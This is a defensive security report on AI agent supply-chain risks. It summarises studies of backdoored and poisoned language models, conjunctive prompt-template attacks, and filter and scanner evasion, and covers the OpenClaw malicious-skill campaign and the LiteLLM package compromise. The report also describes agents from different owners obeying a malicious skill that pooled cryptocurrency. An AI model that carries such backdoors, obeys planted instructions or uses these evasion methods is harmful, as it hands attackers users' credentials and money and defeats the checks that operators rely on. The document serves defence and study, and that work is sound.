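Even a perfect check on personhood would leave this gap, because organisers can recruit real people who would pass it. *Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter* (2017) describes organised review fraud on Dianping, a Chinese site similar to Yelp. Shops paid organisers, who distributed the work through leaders to people with their own accounts. The leaders checked the quality of the reviews, and a tutorial explained how to imitate an ordinary user.

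An audit report on a voting system should therefore state how many verified owners took part and which links between them the auditor looked for. Inspecting credentials cannot show that 1,000 agents are independent. If a decision is important enough to need independent opinions, the company has to choose the sources itself, for example by finding two of the supplier's past customers without the supplier's help and phoning them.

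## Tampered models and remote agents

The purchasing company can know who owns an agent without knowing whether the agent has been compromised. An honest haulage firm might unknowingly run a quoting agent whose prompt somebody has altered, or whose model learned a hidden behaviour in training.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) classifies dormant implants by location. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that waits for a trigger, can be in the model's weights. A similar rule can also be in a prompt, a memory store or a plugin, with the model itself unchanged. Both can lead to the same harmful action, but investigators need different evidence to find them, and replacing the model removes only the backdoor in the weights. Researchers have demonstrated the separate parts of such attacks, but Matsuoka found no public case up to 5 August 2026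 in which a dormant implant led to coordinated destruction across many agents.

### A phrase and a template that act together

In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) studied an implant in a prompt, using a system in which a client agent splits a user's request into segments and sends each one to a remote agent. The attacker alters one remote agent's template, the fixed text that the agent combines with each segment before passing both to its model. The attacker also puts a harmless-looking phrase, called a key, into one segment of the request. The attacker intends the agent to misbehave only when the segment containing the key reaches the altered template.

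Suppose the purchasing system asks outside agents for delivery quotes. An attacker has added an unremarkable rule about promotional codes to one agent's template and emailed a code to likely customers. An employee pastes the code into a request. The company's filter finds only a promotional code, and the company can't read the template because it belongs to somebody else. In an ordinary prompt injection, a filter can at least inspect the whole malicious instruction.

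Arif and colleagues tested three layouts. In a star, the client sends every segment directly to a remote agent. In a chain, segments pass along a line of agents. In a directed acyclic graph, messages follow branching paths that never loop back. The researchers compared unplanned attacks with attacks that optimised the routing and the positions of the key and the template.

| Model | Average success before optimisation | Average after | Range across layouts after |
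|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 23% | 60% | 40–100% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 60% | 40–100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 33% | 65% | 30–100% |

The attack's chance of success is roughly the chance that the key reaches the altered agent multiplied by the chance that the template then works. In the simulation, a segment about the user's account reaches that agent with probability α, and adding the key raises this to α + ρ, capped at 1. With GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded 22% of the time at ρ = 0, 51% at 0.4 and 73% at 0.8.

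Arif and colleagues treat ρ as something an attacker can raise through wording, but in the experiment they set it directly. A real attacker would have to find wording that draws requests to one agent without being able to see the router. The researchers acknowledge that their router is abstract and that the results don't describe any particular product. A company that sends delivery requests only to a fixed list of hauliers would leave the attacker much less to influence.

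The results also support the idea that each half is harmless alone less strongly than the paper claims. The paper reports near-zero activation when only one half is present, but in one layout the optimised template alone triggered the behaviour in about 50% of runs with Mistral-7B and 40% with Gemma-2B. A customer would notice a template like that after a few ordinary requests. In the tests on GPT-5-mini the rate was 2–3%, and at 3% an auditor would need about 100 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

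### Filters that read one message at a time

The researchers tested PromptGuard and four versions of Llama Guard, which are filters that classify individual prompts or outputs. They scored each filter by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The larger filters caught a fair number of unoptimised attacks. Every filter scored much lower against optimised attacks, and the smaller filters' scores fell almost to zero.

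Arif and colleagues explain that neither half looks malicious on its own. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filters had detected something before the optimisation, which changed the text's placement but not its content. The split is still a practical problem, because a filter at the purchasing company scans the key without the template, and a filter at the haulier may scan both without detecting that the combination matters.

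Two broader controls helped a little. Restricting agents to an approved list of tools reduced the attack's success on a closed model from 73% to 62%, and showing each agent only its own segment reduced it to 58%. The tool list may be more effective than these figures suggest, because an attack counted as successful if the agent's output contained a marker word, which requires no tool. An agent could print the marker and still be unable to transfer money because it had no access to the bank.

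Arif and colleagues suggest tracking where text came from and which agents handled it. The purchasing company could also replace free text with a form that has fields for the address, weight and date, and have ordinary software reject anything else, such as a promotional code. The form wouldn't work for requests that need a conversation, and an attacker could still try to hide a key in a permitted value, such as an unusual weight.

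### Poisoning with 250 documents

An attacker can try to plant the hidden rule in the model itself by poisoning its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how much text this takes. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the data. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

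Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

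Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered instead. They found the same when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger, using between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples alongside the poisoned ones. However, fine-tuning data usually comes from fewer, more controlled sources than web text, so an attacker would find it harder to reach.

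The 250-document result is for a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, which could disrupt a purchasing system but wouldn't send money to a thief. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant behaviours such as writing vulnerable code or bypassing safety rules. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

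### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models on a poisoned web corpus, then put them through three stages of clean training to produce agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an attacker's server, which would give the attacker control of the machine.

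They used two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear naturally on a target company's computers. The table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size | File path | Rare characters |
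|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, that stated the rule as a fact. Imitation conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger did much worse, at 3.2% for the largest model and the file-path trigger. Hu and colleagues think later training overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than a belief about what a situation requires. The documents are also harder to filter out of training data, because they look much more like normal web text than staged conversations do.

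These results came from a corpus with about 500,000 poisoned documents (0.1% of the total), far more than 250. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare-character trigger, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues did not test such small amounts with the more effective file-path trigger. So nobody has yet shown that 250 web documents can produce a dangerous agent. However, success rose with model size, and the largest model tested was small by current standards.

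An attacker also has to get the documents into the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance of doing this by posting comments on web pages. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Together, these rates give each attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of success, so getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts. An attacker who tried only crawled pages with comments would need about 6,300, if the sites accepted every post. The study simulated the posts and tested one open data pipeline, so the rate for a commercial developer could be quite different.

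Graf and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened the effect of their poison, which made models prefer one brand to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. The effect faded more in larger models, the opposite of Hu and colleagues' trend. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. Perhaps the results differ because ordinary training examples correct a general preference but rarely contain the trigger for a hidden command. The studies also used different data, models and later training, so it is too early to say that larger models are always easier to poison.

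### Backdoors that no examination can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. A dishonest trainer could keep a secret key that lets them turn any rejected application into an approved one with a tiny change, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. The bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the model on its past applications.

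The first construction uses digital signatures. The trainer adds a component that checks whether certain small details of the input form a valid signature and changes the answer if they do. Otherwise the model behaves as before. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and original models differ, so testing the model's answers can't reveal the backdoor as long as the signature scheme is secure. The construction works for any classifier, but the guarantee doesn't cover someone who can inspect the model's internals.

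A second set of constructions withstands inspection of the weights and training data too. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and honest data, but secretly chooses the "random" numbers that the algorithm starts from. The proofs cover two simple kinds of model and rest on different assumptions:

- **Random Fourier features**, a method that passes inputs through many randomly chosen waves. Detecting the backdoor would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, which roughly means telling pure noise from noise with a faint repeating pattern. Cryptographers have tied its difficulty to hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.
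- **Networks with one hidden layer of random units.** Here detection would require finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables (sparse principal component analysis). The evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem, where the task is to find a fully connected group hidden in a random network.

"Undetectable" here means that no efficient method can detect the backdoor if these assumptions hold. The second set of proofs doesn't apply to language models, because they have many layers and training changes their weights over many steps. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether those backdoors would survive further training. Their result is a good reason to doubt any promise to certify an arbitrary model as clean, but it doesn't show that a given language model has an undetectable backdoor.

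A defender can also disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to inputs, which works if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes are. In the loan example, rounding every amount to the nearest hundred would destroy a signature in the last digits, unless the trainer had expected this and hidden the signature elsewhere.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if an attacker plants a trigger rule only through the labels of training examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn the rule too. The defender can do this by running the same training process that learned the attacker's rule. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were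 consistent with this.

The proof doesn't cover attackers who write the trigger rule directly into the weights or control the randomness of training, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions. It also covers only reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether one exists. To reconstruct it, the defender needs a set of inputs that set off the backdoor, which a company that has just downloaded a model doesn't have.

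### Scanning a model

Practical scanners look for the side effects of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three: a backdoored model tends to concentrate on the trigger and ignore the rest of the prompt, it can leak fragments of the poisoned training data, and part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner extracts memorised text from the model and ranks pieces of it as possible triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms.

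The scanner needs the weights, so a company that rents a model over the internet can't use it. Microsoft advises using it alongside other defences. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. The command in Hu and colleagues' experiment was fixed, which should help, but the file-path trigger could be any of a broad family of ordinary strings. Testing the scanner on those models would be worthwhile.

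Other methods give partial clues. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" highest, but none of them activated the backdoor. The phrases could point an analyst towards the trigger, but an automatic test of them would have passed the model. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), internal features almost perfectly separated prompts with a trigger from those without one, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and the features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour.

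### Who can build which mitigation

| Mitigation | Accountable owner | Build phase | Evidence | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of where weights and training data came from | Model provider | Model development and release | List of data sources and filters; published fingerprints of the weight files | Poison in a source that everyone considers legitimate |
| Pinned model versions and acceptance tests | Application developer | Integration and testing; again at every version change | Matching fingerprints of the tested and running files; records of the agent's actions in tests | A backdoor whose trigger the tests don't contain |
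| Restricted permissions | System designer | Design | Forbidden actions refused in a test with the model replaced by a hostile script | Harm through permitted actions |
| Varied models | System designer | Design | The rate at which the models fail on the same cases | Shared data, shared instructions or a common base model |
| Control of a remote agent's template | Remote agent's operator | Release and operation | Log of changes and approvals; an outside audit | An operator who is dishonest |

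Provenance records help an investigator find every model that used a poisoned source, although listing a source does not make it clean. They also let a buyer ask about particular weaknesses, for example whether the provider removed web comments before training, a measure that Graf and colleagues propose. Chu has published a format for an agent's bill of materials, which could keep this information with the deployed system.

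Pinning means running one fixed version until somebody approves another. It stops an attacker from swapping the model after the acceptance test, but a model that was poisoned before the test will still match its fingerprint. For a rented model, the developer can usually pin only a version name and has to trust the provider not to change the model behind it. A remote agent may not have a version name, so the developer should repeat the acceptance test at irregular intervals.

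Ordinary acceptance tests are nearly useless for detecting a good backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones on normal tasks and, without the trigger, produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of samples. The rule of three doesn't help either, because 3,000 clean results are no evidence about inputs that contain the trigger. The purchasing company has a better chance of finding a backdoor if it tests with its own file paths, supplier names and order numbers, in an isolated environment that records every attempted action. This might expose a backdoor aimed at the company, but not one triggered by a rare string.

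As with a dishonest partner, restricted permissions limit the damage even if nobody finds the backdoor. Hu and colleagues also consider controls on the agent's actions more practical than guaranteeing clean data. The payment agent doesn't need tools for running commands or downloading programs, and their backdoor would do nothing without them. A backdoor that approved false invoices would still be dangerous, and the payee check would have to stop the payment.

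### Do several models give independent checks?

A designer might have three models from different companies review each payment. If each model approves 5% of malicious invoices and their errors are independent, all three will approve one in 8,000 (0.05³). If instead 2% of malicious invoices exploit a weakness that all three share, and each model still approves 5% overall, all three will approve about one in 50. Adding a fourth or fifth model with the same weakness would hardly change that rate.

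Shared weaknesses are likely. Graf and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in one open training corpus and all of the documents in two others. A poisoned page could therefore reach several developers at once. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, models of all three sizes learned the backdoor from the same poisoned data, though they acted on it at very different rates. Matsuoka warns that widely distributed components can make many agents fail together.

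Conjunctive attacks don't require the models to share training data. Arif and colleagues' method worked on all five models they tried, because any model that follows instructions may follow a bad template. Replacing the model behind the haulier's agent would leave the template in place. Similarly, three models that read the same false note about a supplier may all treat it as true.

Using different models still has some value. A backdoor planted in one company's fine-tuning data is unlikely to be in another company's model. Even if two models share a backdoor that makes an agent run a command, the model reviewing the command might still object, because the attacker designed the backdoor for a different task. None of these studies measured how often that happens.

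A team can measure part of the overlap between two models' errors. Suppose it gives both models the same 1,000 malicious invoices and each approves 50. If the errors were independent, about 2 or 3 invoices would get past both. If 30 actually do, the second model catches only 20 of the 50 that the first one missed. The team should also ask the suppliers whether the models come from a common base, since two products with different names may be versions of the same open-weight model.

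Such a test can't detect a trigger that isn't among the 1,000 invoices. For payments, a better second check is one that works differently, such as the payee check or a clerk's call to the supplier.

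## OpenClaw and its malicious add-ons

In early 2026, attackers published hundreds of malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. An attacker can run code on other people's computers by publishing a useful-looking add-on for their agents and waiting for them to install it. This avoids the work of poisoning a model's training data, which takes a lot of effort.

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and can run commands, change files and connect to websites. The project was first called Clawdbot, then briefly Moltbot, and took its present name after a trademark request, according to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026). Its stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, rose from 100,000 in January to 250,000 by March (NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs*).

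An OpenClaw skill is a small package built around a text file of instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts. Most users get their skills from ClawHub, a public registry. An attacker can hide harmful instructions in the text or harmful code in the scripts. OpenClaw also has plugins, which run inside the program itself. OpenClaw treats plugins as trusted code, according to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-ff98-w8hj-qrxf* (2026).

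### Three threats traced to code

Huang's *OpenClaw Threat Model* (2026) applies MAESTRO's seven layers to OpenClaw and lists 39 threats, most with the source files concerned. An auditor can open those files and check what the code does when it detects a problem, which isn't possible with OWASP's hypothetical expense system.

| Threat | Code that Huang cites | Does it block or warn? | What remains |
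|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the keys for model providers from a configuration file | `config.ts` and `audit.ts` | The first rejects a file that every user of the computer can read; the second only reports it | Any program running under the owner's account can read the keys |
| An uploaded document or image contains hidden instructions | Two folders of code that process media | Neither; it strips image metadata and document structure, then passes on the rest | Instructions in the visible text |
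| A skill runs harmful code with the agent's permissions | `skill-scanner.ts` | Either, according to Huang; only warns, according to the project's tests | Anything the scanner misses or the user ignores |

Exposed keys let a thief use a paid model at the owner's expense. The file permission checks protect the keys from other accounts on the same computer, but not from a skill, which runs under the owner's account. The security firm Koi's report *ClawHavoc 341 malicious ClawedBot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) describes a fake weather skill that read the agent's file of keys and sent the contents to an outside address.

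OpenClaw's own threat model, *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), lists only file permissions as a mitigation for stolen tokens and does not mention the rejection rule that Huang describes. It rates the remaining risk as high because OpenClaw stores tokens as plain text. An auditor could test the rejection rule by making the configuration file readable by everyone and starting the program.

Cleaning **uploaded files** removes instructions from places a person wouldn't look, such as an image's metadata. It can't remove an instruction from the body of an invoice, because the model has to read the body. OpenClaw's document has no separate entry for uploads. For web pages and emails, it describes wrapping outside text in tags and adding a security notice, and rates the remaining risk as high because the model may ignore them. A newer version, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, adds random tag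 boundaries, which should make it harder for an attacker to fake the closing tag, but the model can still ignore the notice.

The scanner for skill code checks each line for dangerous patterns, such as a command that starts another program. Huang writes that a dangerous pattern triggers a warning or a block, depending on its severity. However, the change that added the scanner, OpenClaw's *security*, includes a test in which a skill with a critical finding is installed with only a warning. In a second test, the scan crashes and the installation still continues. Both tests pass only if the skill is not blocked.

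OpenClaw later made plugin installation stricter. Before version 2026.3.31, plugins could install even if a scan failed, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-41377 Detail* in the US vulnerability database. An unofficial guide, *OpenClaw 3.31 4.2 release*, reports that critical findings now block installation unless the user adds an override whose name begins with "dangerously". At least one publisher tells users to add this override whenever they install its plugin manually. The audit on ClawHub's *Privateclaw Plugin Setup* flags this practice.

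A check at installation also cannot catch code that is never installed. GitLab's *GHSA-99qw-6mr3-36qr* (2026) describes how OpenClaw automatically loaded plugins from any project folder the user ran it in. A user who downloaded a malicious project and started OpenClaw there would have run the attacker's code without installing anything.

Huang's file references are a good start, but they don't show that the mitigations work. They lack line numbers and a software version, even though OpenClaw changes quickly. For sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment, the file that supposedly validates the settings has a name ending in `.test.ts`. Developers normally run such files to check their code, so this one probably doesn't protect a running agent. Huang openly marks two entries, the detection of unusual behaviour and regular safety evaluations, as gaps with no code behind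 them.

### The project's own assessment

OpenClaw lists current mitigations, residual risk and recommendations in separate fields for each threat. This makes existing code easier to distinguish from plans than in Huang's entries, which put both in one paragraph. OpenClaw also treats the registry as a greater risk than Huang does. It rates the residual risk of a malicious skill as critical because of "No sandboxing, limited review", and lists no specific mitigation for skills that steal credentials. Huang rates malicious skill code as critical but registry poisoning as only medium.

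The OpenClaw document also describes the weaknesses of ClawHub's early filter. The filter searched each skill's name, summary, metadata and file paths for suspicious words such as "malware" and "stealer", but did not check its code, so an attacker could evade it by avoiding those words. One of the filter's patterns was the name of a fake authentication tool from the first attacks, and was probably added in response to them.

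### What researchers found on ClawHub

In January, security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly demonstrated the danger with a skill called "What Would Elon Do" (404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*). O'Reilly also inflated its download count to more than 4,000, because the registry didn't limit the rate of downloads or check for repeat downloads by the same person (The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*). The count was as easy to fake as votes on Moltbook, which could be inflated with extra accounts.

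Koi then examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it called ClawHavoc. By 16 February the total had risen to 824, but the registry had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%.

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reported 28 malicious skills from 27–29 January and another 386 from 31 January to 2 February. The groups may overlap, because the breakdown of the 386 includes publishers from the first wave. The breakdown also includes at least one skill marked as not malicious. However, OpenSourceMalware and Koi both traced the attacks to the same server address, so the main finding doesn't depend on one company's judgement. One account published 354 of the 386 skills, and these were downloaded almost 7,000 times, although O'Reilly's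 demonstration is a good reason not to count each download as a victim.

Most of the skills used the same simple trick. They offered something popular, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a YouTube summariser, with professional-looking documentation. To meet the listed prerequisites, the user had to download a program or paste a command into a terminal. The program then stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. On Windows it came in a password-protected archive, which automated scanners could not open.

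Two of the six skills outside the main campaign hid a backdoor inside working code, where it ran during an ordinary search. A reviewer who read only the installation instructions would have missed it. OpenClaw's scanner might have missed it too, because the rules Huang lists for it name JavaScript functions and the backdoor was in Python.

### Changes to publishing and scanning

According to early OpenClaw documentation, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could at first publish a skill on ClawHub, which automatically hid skills after more than three users had reported them. OpenSourceMalware saw no evidence of security scanning and found many malicious commands in plain text in the first paragraph of the skills' instructions. Its researchers contacted the maintainers several times before getting a reply, and most of the malicious skills were still available when they last updated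 their report on 3 February.

Within about a week, OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill. ClawHub would block skills flagged as malicious, put a warning on suspicious ones and approve the rest, then rescan every skill daily. OpenClaw warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can contain ordinary-language instructions that direct an agent to do harm but match no virus signature.

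Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills that got through between February and May and found five:

- Two used the same prerequisite trick as the first campaign. One of them had a "Pass" from ClawHub's automated audit until mid-May.
- One added 22 megabytes of padding to a text file, because many scanners skip very large files.
- One gave financial advice but took its product links from the publisher's server, so that the publisher earned commission and could change the recommendations at any time.
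- One got agents belonging to different users to pool cryptocurrency for a token launch from which its operator could profit at other buyers' expense.

OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The pooling scheme is a rare real-world case of harmful coordination between agents with different owners. The agents needed no secret signals because they all followed the same public instructions. Huang rates collusion between agents as a low risk, but that rating covers only sub-agents of a single OpenClaw installation.

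On 1 June, OpenClaw announced a check on skills before they are published. An AI agent reads the results of three scanners and labels each skill clean, suspicious or malicious. Of 67,453 skills, it labelled 206 malicious and 25,504 (38%) suspicious. Many users will probably learn to ignore a warning that appears this often.

The three scanners rarely flagged the same skills. VirusTotal flagged 7.75% of the skills, a set of fixed code rules flagged 6.57%, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which checks for risks such as hidden instructions, flagged 48.71%. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three. Of the 206 malicious skills, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. The agent was given VirusTotal's results before deciding which skills were malicious, so this difference doesn't show that VirusTotal is the more accurate scanner.

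ClawHub has tightened its other rules. Publishers now need a GitHub account at least 14 days old, and OpenClaw's acceptable-use policy forbids obfuscated installation commands. In June, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that attackers or pranksters could publish under official-looking names. ClawHub now has a separate procedure for disputes over names, which OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes.

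### Which came first, and who was responsible?

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 January | O'Reilly's demonstration |
| 27 January | First malicious skill in OpenSourceMalware's timeline |
| 31 January–2 February | Most of the ClawHavoc skills appear |
| 4 February | Date on OpenClaw's threat model |
| By 9 February | VirusTotal scanning announced |
| 20 February | Huang's threat model |
| 1 June | Check before publication announced |

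O'Reilly demonstrated the attack before the campaign, though only a day before if the date in MITRE (2026) is right. Both threat models came after the campaign. OpenClaw's was probably not public until several days after the date on it, because the VirusTotal announcement described a threat model as still to be published. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) covered that announcement on 9 February. The rule that accounts must be a week old suggests that the maintainers expected some abuse, but nobody appears to have added a check of the skills themselves.

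OpenClaw addressed only part of the threat it had documented. In February, it made sandboxing skills its highest priority. In late November, it still listed sandboxing as an immediate task and acknowledged that nothing isolates an installed skill from the agent's privileges. Encrypting tokens, signing updates and pinning versions were also unfinished. OpenClaw had removed VirusTotal scanning from its list of recommendations because it was already in place.

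Neither threat model names anyone accountable for a mitigation. The project made O'Reilly its lead security advisor, and the change that added the threat model, OpenClaw's *docs*, lists O'Reilly under "Security & Trust". That gives people someone to contact, but an advisor isn't necessarily responsible for getting the sandbox built. ClawHub says it does not maintain or patch other people's skills and sends reports of flaws to their publishers. This is reasonable when the flaw is an honest mistake, but the publisher of a malicious skill is the attacker. The registry therefore has to be accountable for what it lists, and a company that installs a skill has to name someone who approves it.

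### What supply-chain mitigations prove

| Mitigation | Accountable owner | Build phase | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | Publisher | Release | The holder of a certain key signed these exact files | Whether the files are harmless; whether the key was stolen |
| Pinned version | Company installing the skill | Integration and testing; again at every update | The installed files are the ones the company chose | Harm in the chosen version; content the skill fetches later |
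| Component inventory | Publisher | Development; updated at every release | Which components the publisher declares | Undeclared components; whether the declared ones are safe |
| Build provenance | Publisher | Release | Which source code and build system produced the package | Malicious source code; a compromised build system |
| Review before publication | Registry | Release | The reviewer found nothing disqualifying at that time | Whatever the reviewer missed |
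| Isolation at run time | Developer of the agent software | Design; checked in integration and testing | The skill can't get past the limits that were tested | Harm within those limits |

A valid **signature** shows who signed a file but doesn't show that the file is harmless. In a campaign on other skill registries and GitHub, attackers packaged the genuine, signed updater of the text editor Notepad++ with a malicious file that the updater loads when it starts. The updater's signature did not cover the malicious file. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that one of these skills was still on a registry in late November with three security audits marked "PASS". A signature on the whole skill would have covered both files, but the attacker could have made that signature too, as with a false agent card.

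**Pinning a skill's version** keeps out later changes, as it does for a model. Attackers have cloned popular skills and added credential-stealing code in later updates, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Pinning would not have helped with the financial-advice skill, because its publisher could change the links without changing the skill. Pinning also delays security fixes, so somebody has to review updates regularly.

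An inventory helps a company trace a malicious component, much as provenance records help it trace poisoned data. It also reveals dependencies that a buyer might not expect. For example, ClawHub's *Openclaw Skill Scanner*, an add-on meant to protect users from bad skills, relies on code it downloads from elsewhere. However, an inventory of software packages would not cover written instructions telling the user to install a program, which is how most of the ClawHavoc skills worked.

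**Build provenance** links a package to its source code and the system that built it, so it can expose a package that somebody built elsewhere and uploaded with a stolen password. It offers less protection if the attacker controls the build system. In September, attackers reportedly got into the release process for a genuine OpenClaw plugin and obtained the credentials to publish malicious versions (ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026)). If they had built those versions in the plugin's normal release system, the provenance record could have been accurate without revealing the attack.

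**Isolation**, like restricted permissions, works even if nobody has recognised the skill as malicious. An auditor can test it with a harmless skill that tries to read the file of keys and contact an outside server. The system should block both attempts. But isolation would not have stopped the usual ClawHavoc attack if the user pasted the command into an ordinary terminal, outside the agent's sandbox. It also would not have stopped the biased financial advice, which required no forbidden access.

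The purchasing company can isolate its PDF add-on more strictly than it could a general-purpose skill, because the add-on only has to read one invoice and return text. It needs no network connection, bank credential or access to other files. The payee check would still be needed to catch an altered account number in that text.

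## A security certificate and a poisoned package: LiteLLM

The purchasing company can keep every credential away from its PDF add-on, but the software that connects its agents to their models needs a key for each model provider. LiteLLM is a popular package for this job. It gives developers one interface to more than 100 models and tracks what they spend, according to the news site TechInformed. Some agent frameworks install it automatically, so a team can run LiteLLM without having chosen it.

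On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole passwords and keys. The company behind LiteLLM was advertising two well-known security certifications.

### Two poisoned versions

The malicious versions were 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys, and sent them to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file that ran every time Python started, even in programs that did not use LiteLLM. A bug in the malware caused a crash, which led a researcher at FutureSearch to discover it.

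Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that the first went up at 10:39 UTC and that PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, quarantined both after about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes and says the first complaint came only after 1 hour 19 minutes.

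PyPI's figure is more plausible. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 downloads, even if every one was of the newest version. The difference matters to anyone searching old logs for signs of infection. LiteLLM sensibly tells users to check everything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00, by which time the files had been deleted.

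### How the attackers reached the release process

Dholakia and Jaff believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code. Attackers had published malicious versions of Trivy on 19 March. LiteLLM had not pinned its version of Trivy, and the scanner ran in the same environment as the steps that publish new releases. That environment also contained the long-lived passwords for publishing to PyPI, so the scanner could read them.

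With a stolen password, the attackers could upload packages directly to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code. Build provenance would have helped, because neither poisoned package came from the usual release system. LiteLLM's hosted service and its official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) did not use the poisoned packages.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate. Its staff and a second security firm, Veria Labs, found no sign of tampering in the previous 20 versions. On 30 March, LiteLLM published a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt release system.

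The table lists the weaknesses as rows for a traceability record. The mitigations come from LiteLLM's plans and PyPI's advice, while the owners and tests are suggestions.

| Weakness | Mitigation | Accountable owner | Build phase | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scanner shared an environment with the publishing steps | Separate environments for tests, scans and publishing | LiteLLM's head of release engineering | Design | A script in the scanning step looks for publishing credentials and finds none |
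| Publishing passwords stayed valid for a long time | Short-lived credentials | The same | Development | PyPI's list of active passwords for the project is empty |
| LiteLLM ran whatever version of Trivy it received | A pinned version, checked by its fingerprint | The same | Development; again at every update | The build stops when a tester substitutes a different file |
| Customers installed new versions of LiteLLM immediately | A lock file, and a waiting period before updates | Customer's head of application development | Integration and testing; then operation | The customer's build refuses a package published that day |

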